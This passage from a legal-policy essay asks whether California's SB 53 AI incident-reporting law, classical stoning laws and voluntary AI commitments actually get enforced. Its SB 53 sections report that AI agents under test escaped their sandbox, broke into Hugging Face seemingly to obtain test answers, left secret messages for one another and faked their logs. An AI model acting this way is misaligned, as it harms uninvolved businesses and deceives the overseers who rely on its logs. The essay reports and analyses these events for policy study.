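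Three of the four kinds of event require actual harm. This fits poorly with one of the legislature's reasons for the law, which was to alert the government when advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who work on AI law, argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that the state would hear about a disaster on that scale anyway, so such reports would tell officials little they did not know. That goes slightly too far, because the police may know that people died without knowing that an AI model was involved, but a report made after the deaths still comes too late to serve as an early warning.

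Legislators knew that their late amendments had narrowed the trigger. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill analysis for the final hearing, stated that certain kinds of critical safety incident now covered only "those that actually result in harm". The harm requirement was therefore a deliberate obstacle, as the rules for proving zina were on Abou El Fadl's account, though the jurists were trying to spare people from a penalty and California's legislators were bargaining over a bill.

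### The Hugging Face breach

While OpenAI was testing its agents for hacking ability in July 2026, they escaped their isolated test environment. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible.

On 10 August two committees of the California Assembly held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told them that frontier models had broken into the live systems of businesses that had no part in the tests, with no human directing them. He said these were the first publicly confirmed cases, and that the state knew about them because the companies had chosen to disclose them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether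 anyone had filed a report under SB 53. Snow replied that the OpenAI incident had not met the law's threshold. No one explains which condition was not met in the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

Nobody has reported any deaths or injuries from the breach, and the damage came nowhere near $1 billion. That rules out the three kinds of incident that require harm. The remaining kind, deception, is missing from many descriptions of the law. The committees' background paper, the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), mentions only incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Bauer-Kahan asked Snow about 50 casualties and a billion dollars. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* likewise describes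 the law as covering only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm. If the people who oversee the law and report on it overlook the one part that might have applied, the Office of Emergency Services may have overlooked it too, and Snow's answer does not settle whether it did.

An incident counts as deception under the law only if the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The model must also have done this outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena examined these conditions in July and found that each is open to argument.

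They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, since the agents bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the agents might simply have used every means they had to finish the task, and in July nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a review of the incident. According to Mission Local, METR reported that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks very much like deceiving the people who monitor them, which makes this condition considerably easier to meet than it seemed when Snow testified.

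The condition about evaluations is also probably met. The statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, such as a test in which researchers tempt a model to lie to them. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but OpenAI wanted to find out how well its models could hack. Arnold and Llerena saw no sign that the company had planned for an attack on a real business.

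Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to show. Arnold and Llerena think the breach was far from an event that could kill dozens of people. They add that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible damage, so greater hacking skill cannot be enough by itself. However, the agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and escaped the developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct listed in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The condition also concerns what an incident demonstrates about risk, and an incident can demonstrate a danger without doing much damage. But the law does not specify how large an increase is material or what to compare it with, so a cautious official could easily decide that the breach did not meet the condition.

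All of this assumes that the agents ran on frontier models as the law defines them, which outsiders cannot check because they cannot see how much computing power a company used in training. At the hearing, Kyla Guru of Anthropic said that one of the models involved in her company's own incidents was not a frontier model, and she asked whether the threshold was still right. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of its tests after the Hugging Face breach and found three cases in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations because someone had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. Guru said the models believed they were still in the exercise. If so, they were not deceiving anyone, and SB 53 would not require a report of these intrusions even if every other condition held.

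A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make companies report "every cybersecurity incident". That is true, and requiring it would overwhelm a small office with reports of stolen passwords, but hardly anyone had asked for it. The legislators wanted to know why the law did not cover the incident in which a developer's own models had attacked a stranger. The attorney general has since opened an investigation, and Arnold and Llerena want states to lower the threshold for reporting.

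### When a high bar makes sense

A saying attributed to the Prophet holds that it is better for a judge to err in pardoning than in punishing. Demanding overwhelming proof makes sense when the punishment is death, because a wrongful stoning cannot be undone, whereas a wrongful acquittal leaves a private act unpunished.

With incident reports, by contrast, failing to report can do more harm than reporting unnecessarily. A report under SB 53 consists of the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, and it is exempt from California's public records law. An unnecessary report takes some of a developer's staff time, while a missing one may leave the state unaware of a danger. The law also requires developers to know a great deal before they report. Arnold and Llerena argue that nobody may be able to tell whether an incident involved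 deception or increased the risk to the public until someone has investigated it, and that reports are meant to make such an investigation possible.

Developers have some reason to be cautious about reporting. To explain why an incident qualifies, a company would have to state in writing that its model had deceived it and had shown an increased risk of catastrophe, and officials may pass that report on to other agencies. The company's lawyers will want to be very sure before they sign such a statement, and they can find more reasons not to sign if the law contains more conditions.

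In practice, the deception provision depends on something close to a confession because, as with zina, the only witnesses to a model's deception are usually the people who would have to confess. The state's reporting portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, also accepts reports from the public, but outsiders can rarely know what happened. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and could tell that an AI agent was behind it, but learned whose agent it was only when OpenAI made the connection. It could not have known whether the agents had deceived OpenAI.

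### How stacked conditions multiply

A little arithmetic shows how quickly a list of conditions can defeat a rule. Suppose someone reads about an incident like the Hugging Face breach and estimates the chance that an official would find each condition met. The numbers here are invented. The reader gives a chance of 0.7 that the model deceived its developer, 0.7 that this happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit deception, and 0.2 that it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

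0.7 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.098,

or about one in ten. Two of the conditions are more likely than not, and yet the law would probably not apply.

A test of whether a rule is usable should start with its least likely condition, because that condition has the most influence on the overall chance. Evidence of faked logs might raise the chance of deception from 0.7 to 0.95, but the overall chance would rise only to about 13 per cent. Even if the first two conditions were certain, the overall chance could not exceed 20 per cent. If legislators instead redefined increased risk so that its chance rose from 0.2 to 0.7, the overall chance would reach 34 per cent.

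However, the conditions are rarely independent. An elaborate deception, for example, would be both easier to recognise as deception and more alarming. Suppose that once an official has found the first two conditions met, the chance of the third rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about one in seven. If every incident that shows increased risk also meets the other two conditions, the overall chance reaches its maximum of 0.2, which is the chance of the least likely condition alone.

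Dependence between the conditions can also lower the overall chance. Developers are most likely to discover alarming deception in tests designed to provoke it, but the law excludes those tests. If the chance of the third condition falls to 0.1 once the first two are met, the overall chance is about one in twenty. In the worst case, the conditions never occur together, so the rule can never apply even though each condition is met fairly often. The overall chance can therefore be anywhere from zero to one in five with the same three starting numbers.

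The four witnesses to zina depend on each other too. If one man was in a position to see the act, the others with him probably were as well, so multiplying four separate probabilities would underestimate the chance of having four witnesses. Each witness also has a reason to stay silent unless the other three will testify, because if fewer than four speak, those who do can be punished for false accusation.

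SB 53 also contains duties that do not depend on an incident. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments for internal use of its models. It must also publish a report whenever it releases a new frontier model. These duties apply without anyone having to decide whether a model was deceptive or how much risk is material, and anyone can check whether the company has published the required reports.

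## Finding out who can apply the rule and what stops them

Even when an event meets every condition of a rule, nothing happens unless someone starts a case. That person needs the legal power to do so, evidence of what happened and a reason to make the effort. The case then depends on other people. A stoning in Pakistan, for example, would need a complainant, police who investigate, a trial judge who convicts, appeal judges who confirm the sentence and officials who carry it out. Any one of them can stop it. To judge whether officials will apply a rule, a reader can list the people it depends on and ask what each would gain or lose by going ahead.

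### Who would report a breach

Many cases start when someone sees a breach and reports it to the authorities. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2017) presents a mathematical model of when people do this. Each person in the model chooses how far to go in some activity, such as evading tax or selling shoddy goods, and is then randomly paired with a partner. People are worse off the more their behaviour differs from their partner's, and everyone is worse off when average behaviour gets worse. The law sets a limit on the activity, and anyone caught exceeding it pays a fine and must cut back to the limit.

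The authorities catch offenders partly through reports from their partners. A law-abiding partner has a reason to report, because forcing the offender down to the limit brings their behaviour closer together and reduces the harm to everyone. A partner who is also breaking the law keeps quiet, since an investigation might expose them both. The number of reports therefore depends on the social norm, by which Acemoglu and Jackson mean the range of behaviour people expect from one another. If a law forbids what most people do, most of them prefer to break it. Few people can then safely report anyone, so the risk of getting caught falls and still more people break the law.

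A simplified example with invented numbers shows how people can obey a strict law less than a mild one. It leaves out their wish to behave like their partners. Suppose 100 fishers would each like to catch a different amount, from 1 basket a day up to 100. The law sets a limit of L baskets, and a fisher who breaks it gains the extra baskets. One other fisher, picked at random, sees each catch and reports it if it is illegal, but only if he obeys the law himself. The fine is worth 50 baskets. If N of the 100 fishers obey, an offender can expect to lose 50 × N/100 baskets, which is N/2. Fishers therefore obey if they want no more than L + N/2 baskets. Since N is the number who obey,

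N = L + N/2, so N = 2L.

With a limit of 40 baskets, 80 fishers obey. Suppose the government suddenly lowers the limit to 20. At first 80 fishers are still willing to report, so the expected fine is 40 baskets and everyone who wants more than 60 breaks the law. That leaves only 60 willing to report. The expected fine drops to 30 baskets, and everyone who wants more than 50 breaks the law. The decline continues until only 40 fishers obey. The other 60 catch as much as they like, and all of them exceed the old limit of 40 baskets, which only 20 people exceeded when it was the law.

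In the full model, legislators can avoid this by tightening the law gradually. A mild limit that most people obey brings average behaviour down, and because people want to match one another, they then choose to do less themselves. Legislators can later lower the limit again without losing the people who report violations. Another of the model's results, described on the economics site VoxEU, is that people who break one law cannot safely report breaches of a different one, so an unpopular law can weaken the enforcement of others.

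In the model, whoever sees a breach suffers from it. This fits zina (extramarital sex) badly, because both members of a consenting couple are offenders, and an outsider who accuses them risks eighty lashes. The model also leaves out how a witness feels about the penalty. Someone may strongly disapprove of adultery and still not want to get a neighbour stoned, so a harsh penalty can discourage reports even where the conduct is both illegal and socially disapproved of. Where the penalty itself is popular, people may be eager to report, as the vigilante groups in northern Nigeria were.

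Employees are usually the first to know when an AI company breaks its own rules. Jackson told Stanford News (2014) that it is very hard to remove the stigma from whistle-blowing, because it often means reporting on one's own community. Other developers may also hear of a breach, but a developer that has had similar incidents has little reason to publicize a rival's. Still, there are only a handful of frontier developers, and a model of random encounters in a large population does not predict well what one determined employee will do.

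SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting dangers. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of employees covered and weakened the safeguards. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It leaves out an engineer who notices a danger while doing other work. California's general whistleblower law protects that engineer if she reports a suspected breach of the law, but not if she reports a danger that breaks no law. Because SB 53 lets companies write their own safety frameworks, many serious dangers may break no law, which would leave her unprotected if she reported them.

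### Who can bring a case

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious it is, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, but a business that an AI agent has attacked cannot sue the developer under the law. Enforcement therefore depends on one elected official who has many other laws to enforce.

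He also has to show that a company broke a framework that it wrote and interprets itself. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without the safeguards that the framework required at that level. Those safeguards are supposed to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

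OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified this in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. OpenAI's tests had not found long-range autonomy, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. But OpenAI said it had no definitive test for such autonomy and relied on indirect ones. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for autonomous work.

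A judge could reject OpenAI's reading, but only if the attorney general sues. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nothing more seems to have become public. He may have looked into the complaint and decided that OpenAI was right. He also had reasons to wait, since a dispute over wording, with no victim, would have been a risky first case under a new law. If he had lost, other companies might have felt free to read their own frameworks loosely.

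Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company only has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it. Even these duties are hard to enforce if the company can settle doubts about its plan in its own favour on the day it releases a model.

The Hugging Face breach gave the attorney general, Rob Bonta, a much stronger reason to act, and he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Both grounds are much older than SB 53 and apply to all kinds of business. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint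 for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites both grounds but not SB 53. Neither ground requires Bonta to prove that the breach was a critical safety incident.

Bonta still needs evidence, and OpenAI holds most of it. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a formal demand for information at the end of September. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but he says it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes this alleged obstruction as a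 central part of the suit.

OpenAI says it has worked constructively with Bonta's office and that he is singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on these claims. Even if OpenAI cooperates fully, it may not have much to hand over, because it says it learned of the attack days later, and only when Hugging Face told it. The lawsuit may help Bonta get evidence, since a judge can order OpenAI to disclose documents.

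Private plaintiffs can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, without waiting for the attorney general. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profit groups ask a San Francisco court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for campaign groups, and they cannot collect SB 53's penalties.

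### How appeals stop a sentence

Pakistan's 1979 ordinance forbids officials to carry out a stoning until the appeal court has confirmed the sentence. A trial judge can therefore order the penalty without expecting anyone to die. That may make the sentence easier to pass, and it leaves the real decision to judges further from local pressure.

In April 2002 a court in Kohat, in north-western Pakistan, sentenced Zafran Bibi to stoning, and lawyers there pooled their money for her appeal. Other lawyers told Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, that the sentence could not survive. In their view, filing an appeal counted as retracting her confession, which ruled out the hadd penalty. They added that trial courts had ordered stoning in several earlier cases and that the Federal Shariat Court, which hears these appeals, had set those sentences aside. It acquitted Zafran Bibi that June.

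In northern Nigeria, Safiyatu Hussaini and Amina Lawal were taken to court because of their pregnancies and had to rely on lawyers to take up their appeals. Sokoto's Sharia Court of Appeal freed Hussaini on 25 March 2002. The judges found that the alleged act took place before the state's sharia penal code came into force, so the code could not apply. They also held that the trial court had not properly explained the charge to her and that she was entitled to withdraw her confession.

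In August 2002, a higher sharia court in Funtua rejected Lawal's first appeal but postponed the stoning until she had weaned her daughter. Katsina's Sharia Court of Appeal freed her on 25 September 2003, by four votes to one. A single judge had convicted her although the state's law required three, and he had given her no proper chance to understand the charge or defend herself. The majority also let her retract her confession. Lawyers for both women also used the Maliki doctrine of the "sleeping" foetus to raise doubt.

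Neither court said stoning was wrong or unconstitutional. Foreign governments and campaigners were watching both cases, and shortly before the Hussaini ruling Nigeria's justice minister had told the northern governors that punishing Muslims more harshly than other citizens violated the constitution. The judges could free the women on procedural grounds without challenging a code that had strong local support. A later trial court could avoid most of those mistakes, for example by sitting with three judges, but it could not stop a defendant from withdrawing her confession.

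In both systems, a mistaken decision to apply the rule is far easier to correct than a mistaken decision not to, because only the first can be appealed. A woman sentenced to death has a very strong reason to appeal, and she needs only one court to agree with her. When a California official decides that an incident falls below SB 53's reporting threshold, or the attorney general decides not to sue, the law gives victims and legislators no way to appeal.

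### When a court rules on the law itself

Pakistan's Federal Shariat Court can also strike down laws it finds contrary to Islam, as it did with stoning in March 1981. General Zia had introduced the penalty two years earlier, and in 1980 he had set up the court and chosen its five judges. In *Defining Shariʿa*, Ghias (2015) argues that Zia wanted the court to give his government Islamic legitimacy, and that this need for legitimacy gave the judges some freedom to rule against him.

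Four of the five judges held that stoning was not a hadd punishment. One of them, Aftab Hussain, concluded that the Quranic verse prescribing a hundred lashes came later than the main report in favour of stoning and had replaced it. He would still have let rulers impose stoning at their discretion, as ta'zir. Another, Zakaullah Lodhi, thought a hundred lashes was the most any court could order. The government appealed to the Supreme Court, which suspended the ruling, so stoning remained in the law.

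Zia did not punish the judges at first. Within days he purged the country's other senior courts, but left the Shariat Court alone and promoted Lodhi to lead a provincial high court. But his political position was weakening. In February most opposition parties had joined forces to demand elections, and one of the main religious parties had split over whether to join them. Zia needed the remaining religious groups' support.

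On 7 April, forty-five religious scholars came to Zia to protest against the ruling and demand seats on the court. They had asked for seats before. In 1980 one of them, Muhammad Taqi Usmani, had told Zia that judges who knew no Arabic could not decide what agreed with the Quran. This time Zia gave way within a day. On 13 April he amended the constitution to add up to three scholars to the court and to let it review its own decisions.

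The judges' terms lasted only a year, so he could replace most of them by not renewing their appointments. Usmani was one of the three scholars he appointed. Another, Malik Ghulam Ali, had written a booklet attacking the 1981 ruling, and the third, Muhammad Karam Shah, had served on the committee that drafted the Hudood Ordinances. Hussain was the only judge from the original bench who took part in the review. In 1982 the new bench upheld stoning.

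Ghias thinks Zia cared less about stoning than about keeping the religious parties on his side. The timing supports this, because Zia had ignored the scholars' demand in 1980 and tolerated the earlier ruling until he needed the parties' help. Ghias also describes the penalty as largely symbolic. The parties wanted the law to include stoning, and the 1982 ruling gave them that. The ruling did not require the court to confirm any particular sentence, and the court later overturned the ones that reached it.

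The problem with the judges' short terms also arises in AI companies' safety frameworks. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had to judge whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed extra safeguards, but its members work for the company that wanted to release the model. They may well have judged correctly, but outsiders have less reason to trust reviewers whom the company can replace.

### When a higher government can block the rule

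Kelantan's officials could not carry out a stoning even if they all wanted to. Malaysia's constitution reserves most criminal law for the federal parliament. States may punish Muslims for offences against Islam, but only in matters the constitution does not give to parliament, and only with penalties parliament allows. Under a federal act of 1965, amended in 1984, a sharia court can impose at most three years in prison, a fine of 5,000 ringgit and six strokes of the cane.

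In 2016 Abdul Hadi Awang, the leader of the Islamic party PAS, introduced a bill to raise these limits. A later version would have allowed thirty years in prison, a fine of 100,000 ringgit and a hundred strokes. It still would not have permitted a death sentence, and parliament never voted on it. The delay may have suited politicians on both sides. Kamali mentions critics who say Malaysian politicians put the hudud debate aside and revive it before elections.

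The Federal Court, Malaysia's highest court, made the obstacle harder to remove on 9 February 2024. A lawyer, Nik Elin Zurina Nik Abdul Rashid, and her daughter had challenged eighteen provisions of a different Kelantan law, the state's 2019 sharia criminal code. The judges struck down sixteen of them by eight votes to one, including provisions on gambling, sodomy and sexual harassment, because only the federal parliament could legislate on those subjects. They did not rule on the 1993 hudud enactment, but it also covers theft and robbery, which are federal crimes. By the same reasoning, raising the penalty limits would not be enough to make all of that enactment valid.

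In the United States, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and opponents of state AI laws have tried to use this power. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft a federal law to replace them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. By mid-November 2026 a comprehensive AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was before Congress, but it had not passed, as Barmann reports. SB 53 was still in force in early December.

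If Congress overrides state AI laws, SB 53 could end up like Kelantan's enactment, which is still on the books although no official can enforce it. AI companies would not necessarily have fewer rules, because Congress might replace SB 53 with stronger federal duties. But the possibility of an override gives California a reason to be careful about building a long case on SB 53 alone. Bonta's suit is probably at less risk, because Congress is less likely to displace nuisance and unfair competition laws that apply to every business in the state.

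## Counting how often the rule was used when it could have been

Once a rule has been in force for a few years, a reader can check how often anyone has used it. This record is usually better evidence of whether the rule will be applied than its text or its supporters' motives, but a count of zero is easy to misread. Suppose a city bars lorries over ten tonnes from an old bridge, and the police fine nobody all year. Perhaps the drivers of heavy lorries obeyed the sign, perhaps no heavy lorry came that way, or perhaps heavy lorries crossed every day and the police ignored them. The number of fines is the same in each case, so someone also has to count the heavy lorries at the bridge to tell which happened.

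A useful measure of whether officials apply a rule is the number of times they applied it divided by the number of times they could have. For zina (extramarital sex), a broad count of those opportunities would include every such act, and a narrow count would include only the acts that four witnesses or a confession could prove. If officials apply a rule rarely on the broad count but often on the narrow one, the rule's conditions are limiting its use. If they apply it rarely even on the narrow count, they are not bringing cases they could bring.

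### Hadd sentences in Pakistan

Pakistan's courts passed twenty-five hadd sentences in the first decades of the Hudood Ordinances, according to New Politics' *Voices from Prison and a Call for Repeal*, which takes the figure from the lawyers Asma Jahangir and Hina Jilani. Twenty-three of them date from 1980 to 1985, when General Zia ruled under martial law. The state has never stoned anyone under the ordinances. Jahangir and Jilani believe that if the state had carried out even one hadd sentence, Zia's programme would have met far stronger resistance.

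The twenty-five sentences cover all the hudud offences, including theft, which is punished by amputation. Far fewer seem to have been sentences of stoning. Dawn's *FSC acquits Zafran of adultery* called Zafran Bibi's sentence in 2002 the third conviction of this kind since the ordinances began, although lawyers had told the same newspaper there had been several before hers. Isis International's *Grotesque miscarriages of justice now becoming standard* recounts an earlier case, that of Shahida and her second husband, Sarwar. Her first husband had never registered their divorce, and when he wanted her back, a court treated her new marriage as zina and sentenced the couple to stoning.

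People convicted under the ordinances often won on appeal. The political scientist Charles Kennedy examined 480 appeals that the Federal Shariat Court decided between 1980 and 1984. The court fully upheld only 19 per cent of the convictions and acquitted 52 per cent of the appellants (55 per cent in zina cases). Only six of the 480 appeals concerned hadd sentences, four of them for zina. The court upheld none of those four, sending three back to the lower courts and replacing the other with a conviction under ordinary criminal law.

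Trial judges kept convicting people on evidence that the appeal judges did not accept. Kennedy found that the acquittal rate hardly changed from year to year, and that about nine in ten reversals were over the facts of the case, not the meaning of the law. This suggests that the reversals did not happen because trial judges were still learning a new law.

Later figures look similar. In *Sexualization of Sharīʿa*, Abbasi studied about a thousand reported judgments of the Federal Shariat Court and the Supreme Court bench above it. Between 1980 and 2018, the Shariat Court acquitted in 55 per cent of zina appeals and the Supreme Court bench in 34 per cent. He also cites a 70 per cent acquittal rate for the Shariat Court between 1980 and 1987, based on Kennedy's work. Nearly all of these appeals were against ta'zir convictions, which need less proof. Neither court imposed the hadd penalty for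 zina in any of the judgments.

### What zero out of twenty-five can prove

Jahangir and Jilani's account implies that officials carried out none of the twenty-five sentences. Suppose that each sentence had the same probability p of ending in the punishment, whatever happened to the others. The chance that all twenty-five would come to nothing is then

(1 − p)^25.

If p were 5 per cent, this would be 0.95^25, or about 0.28, so a run of twenty-five unused sentences would be unremarkable. If p were 12 per cent, it would be 0.88^25, or about 0.04, and the run would be unlikely. The record therefore fits any true rate from zero up to about 12 per cent. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, estimates this upper limit by dividing three by the number of cases, which here gives 3/25, or 12 per cent. The exact rate at which a run of twenty-five zeros would occur one time in twenty is 11.3 per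 cent.

For stoning alone the evidence is much weaker. If trial courts passed only three such sentences and none was carried out, the same calculation allows a true rate as high as 63 per cent, because even at that rate officials would fail to carry out three sentences in a row about one time in twenty.

The calculation also assumes that each sentence is a separate test, which is doubtful because the same appeal court reviewed them all and most arose under one ruler. If Zia had privately decided that nobody should lose a hand or be stoned, the twenty-five sentences would be closer to one decision than to twenty-five, and they would be little help in predicting what a different ruler would do with different judges. But a reader who knows how the court treats confessions and witnesses has good reason to put the rate well below 12 per cent. The forecast that Pakistan will not stone anyone rests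 mainly on that knowledge, and the count adds only modest support.

### Cases that officials passed over

Full compliance with the law cannot explain Pakistan's zero. The police registered 3,291 cases under the zina ordinance in 2001, and the number rose every year to 3,817 in 2004. Those four years produced more than 14,000 cases but only one known stoning sentence, Zafran Bibi's. Many of the accusations were false, and some concerned other offences in the same ordinance, such as kidnapping. But at least some of the cases must have involved extramarital sex.

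The strict rules of proof explain most of the gap between accusations and hadd sentences. In several of the judgments Abbasi lists, the accused had confessed and then retracted the confession, which bars the penalty. Under the narrow count, these cases were no longer occasions to apply the penalty by the time the appeal court decided them.

In two other cases, appeal judges found that the hadd penalty could have been applied. In one, decided in 1982, four adult Muslim men testified to a rape, which the ordinance punished in the same way as zina, but the trial court imposed a ta'zir sentence. The Federal Shariat Court said the judge should have imposed the hadd penalty, but it had no power to impose it itself. The other case reached the Supreme Court in 1986, where Muhammad Taqi Usmani, one of the scholars Zia had put on the Shariat Court, was by then hearing appeals. He found that the case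 met every condition for the hadd penalty and was surprised that the police, the trial court and the Shariat Court had all failed to pursue it.

So officials could have applied the penalty in at least two cases and did not. Two is a tiny number, but we can learn more from these cases than from thousands in which the proof was missing, because here only the officials prevented the penalty. Usmani wanted it applied and had every reason to notice such cases. His surprise suggests that he did not often see one.

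Published judgments cover only part of what the courts did. Law reports contain 661 zina judgments by the Federal Shariat Court from 1981 to 2018, but according to one report, the court heard 3,399 zina appeals between 1980 and 1987 alone. However, editors of law reports prefer unusual cases, and a confirmed stoning sentence would have been extremely unusual, so they probably didn't miss one.

The record since 2006 is even weaker evidence of what officials would do, because a reform that year barred courts from starting a zina trial under the ordinance until four eyewitnesses were available. *Sacred Texts and Profane Realities*, which covers judgments up to 2024, finds that most judgments reported after the reform concern events before it. A count of zero for those years therefore mostly reflects how few cases could begin.

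### Stoning sentences in other places

Nobody has published a comparable series for the other places with unused stoning laws, so the counts depend on journalists and human rights groups. They tend to hear when a court sentences a woman to death, but may never hear about a case the police dropped.

| Place | Known sentences | Stonings by the state | What is known about occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
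| Pakistan, since 1979 | 25 hadd sentences in one count, at least three of them for stoning | None | Thousands of registered cases, at least two with enough proof |
| Northern Nigeria, since 2000 | At least ten death sentences by 2004, not all for stoning | None reported | No reliable count |
| Sudan, since the 1991 code | At least seven women sentenced to stoning since 2007 | None reported | No reliable count |
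| Mauritania, since 1983 | No published count | None reported | No reliable count |
| Brunei, since April 2019 | None reported | None reported | No reliable count |

Human Rights Watch reported in 2004 that Nigeria's new sharia courts had sentenced at least ten people to death. The authorities had carried out one of these sentences, hanging Sani Yakubu Rodi for murder in January 2002. Trial judges continued to impose death sentences after higher courts freed Safiyatu Hussaini and Amina Lawal. In 2022, a sharia court in Bauchi State sentenced three men to death by stoning for homosexual acts.

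In Sudan, courts sentenced two women to stoning in 2007, two in 2012, one in 2022, and two more whose cases reached an appeal court this year. Several won their appeals, and there is no report that the state stoned any of them. Officials did carry out amputations, another hadd penalty, when President Nimeiri wanted them, so the lack of reported stonings does not show that the state was unable to enforce such penalties.

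Mauritania and Brunei have the emptiest records, which makes them the hardest to interpret. In Mauritania, a couple who committed zina in the 1990s was unlikely to come before a judge who would consider stoning. In Brunei, the moratorium on executions has covered the provision for almost as long as it has been in force. Prosecutors have little reason to seek a sentence they know will not be carried out, and the court record would look the same if there had been no provable cases.

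### Scoring the White House promises

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. Eight more companies joined them that September, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to count how often the companies kept these commitments. They divided the commitments into thirty yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own words. The questions included whether a company had outsiders attack its model to find weaknesses, and whether it limited access to the model's weights to the staff who needed it.

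Two researchers scored every company on every question, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its documents showed that it had taken the action in the question. The two researchers agreed on about 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent.

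The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The study's summary gives an average of 17 per cent, but its results section gives 22.9 per cent. The lower figure must be right. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on the three questions about weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft shared the top score of two points, so the other two, Google and Amazon, must have had one each. That makes eight of the forty-eight available points, or 17 per cent.

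A zero in this study means that the company had published no adequate evidence, but it may still have kept its promise. This matters most for security, where publishing the details could help a thief. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish proof. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how many promises the companies broke, though they fairly measure what the public could check.

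The watermarking scores have the opposite problem. The companies had promised to mark sound and images made by AI so that people could recognise them, and the average score was 92 per cent. But half of the sixteen companies made no models that produce sound or images, and many of these received full marks because they had nothing to mark. The average for the other eight was 84 per cent, which is still the best result for any commitment.

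Even a deserved point does not show that the promise caused the behaviour. Every company reported what its models could do, but it would want to tell customers that anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, a step few companies would take just to attract customers. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies say what they did differently because of a commitment.

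### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City has regulated AI in hiring long enough for researchers to look for the results. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias each year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool.

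In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found eighteen audit reports, from fewer than 5 per cent of the employers, and thirteen notices to applicants.

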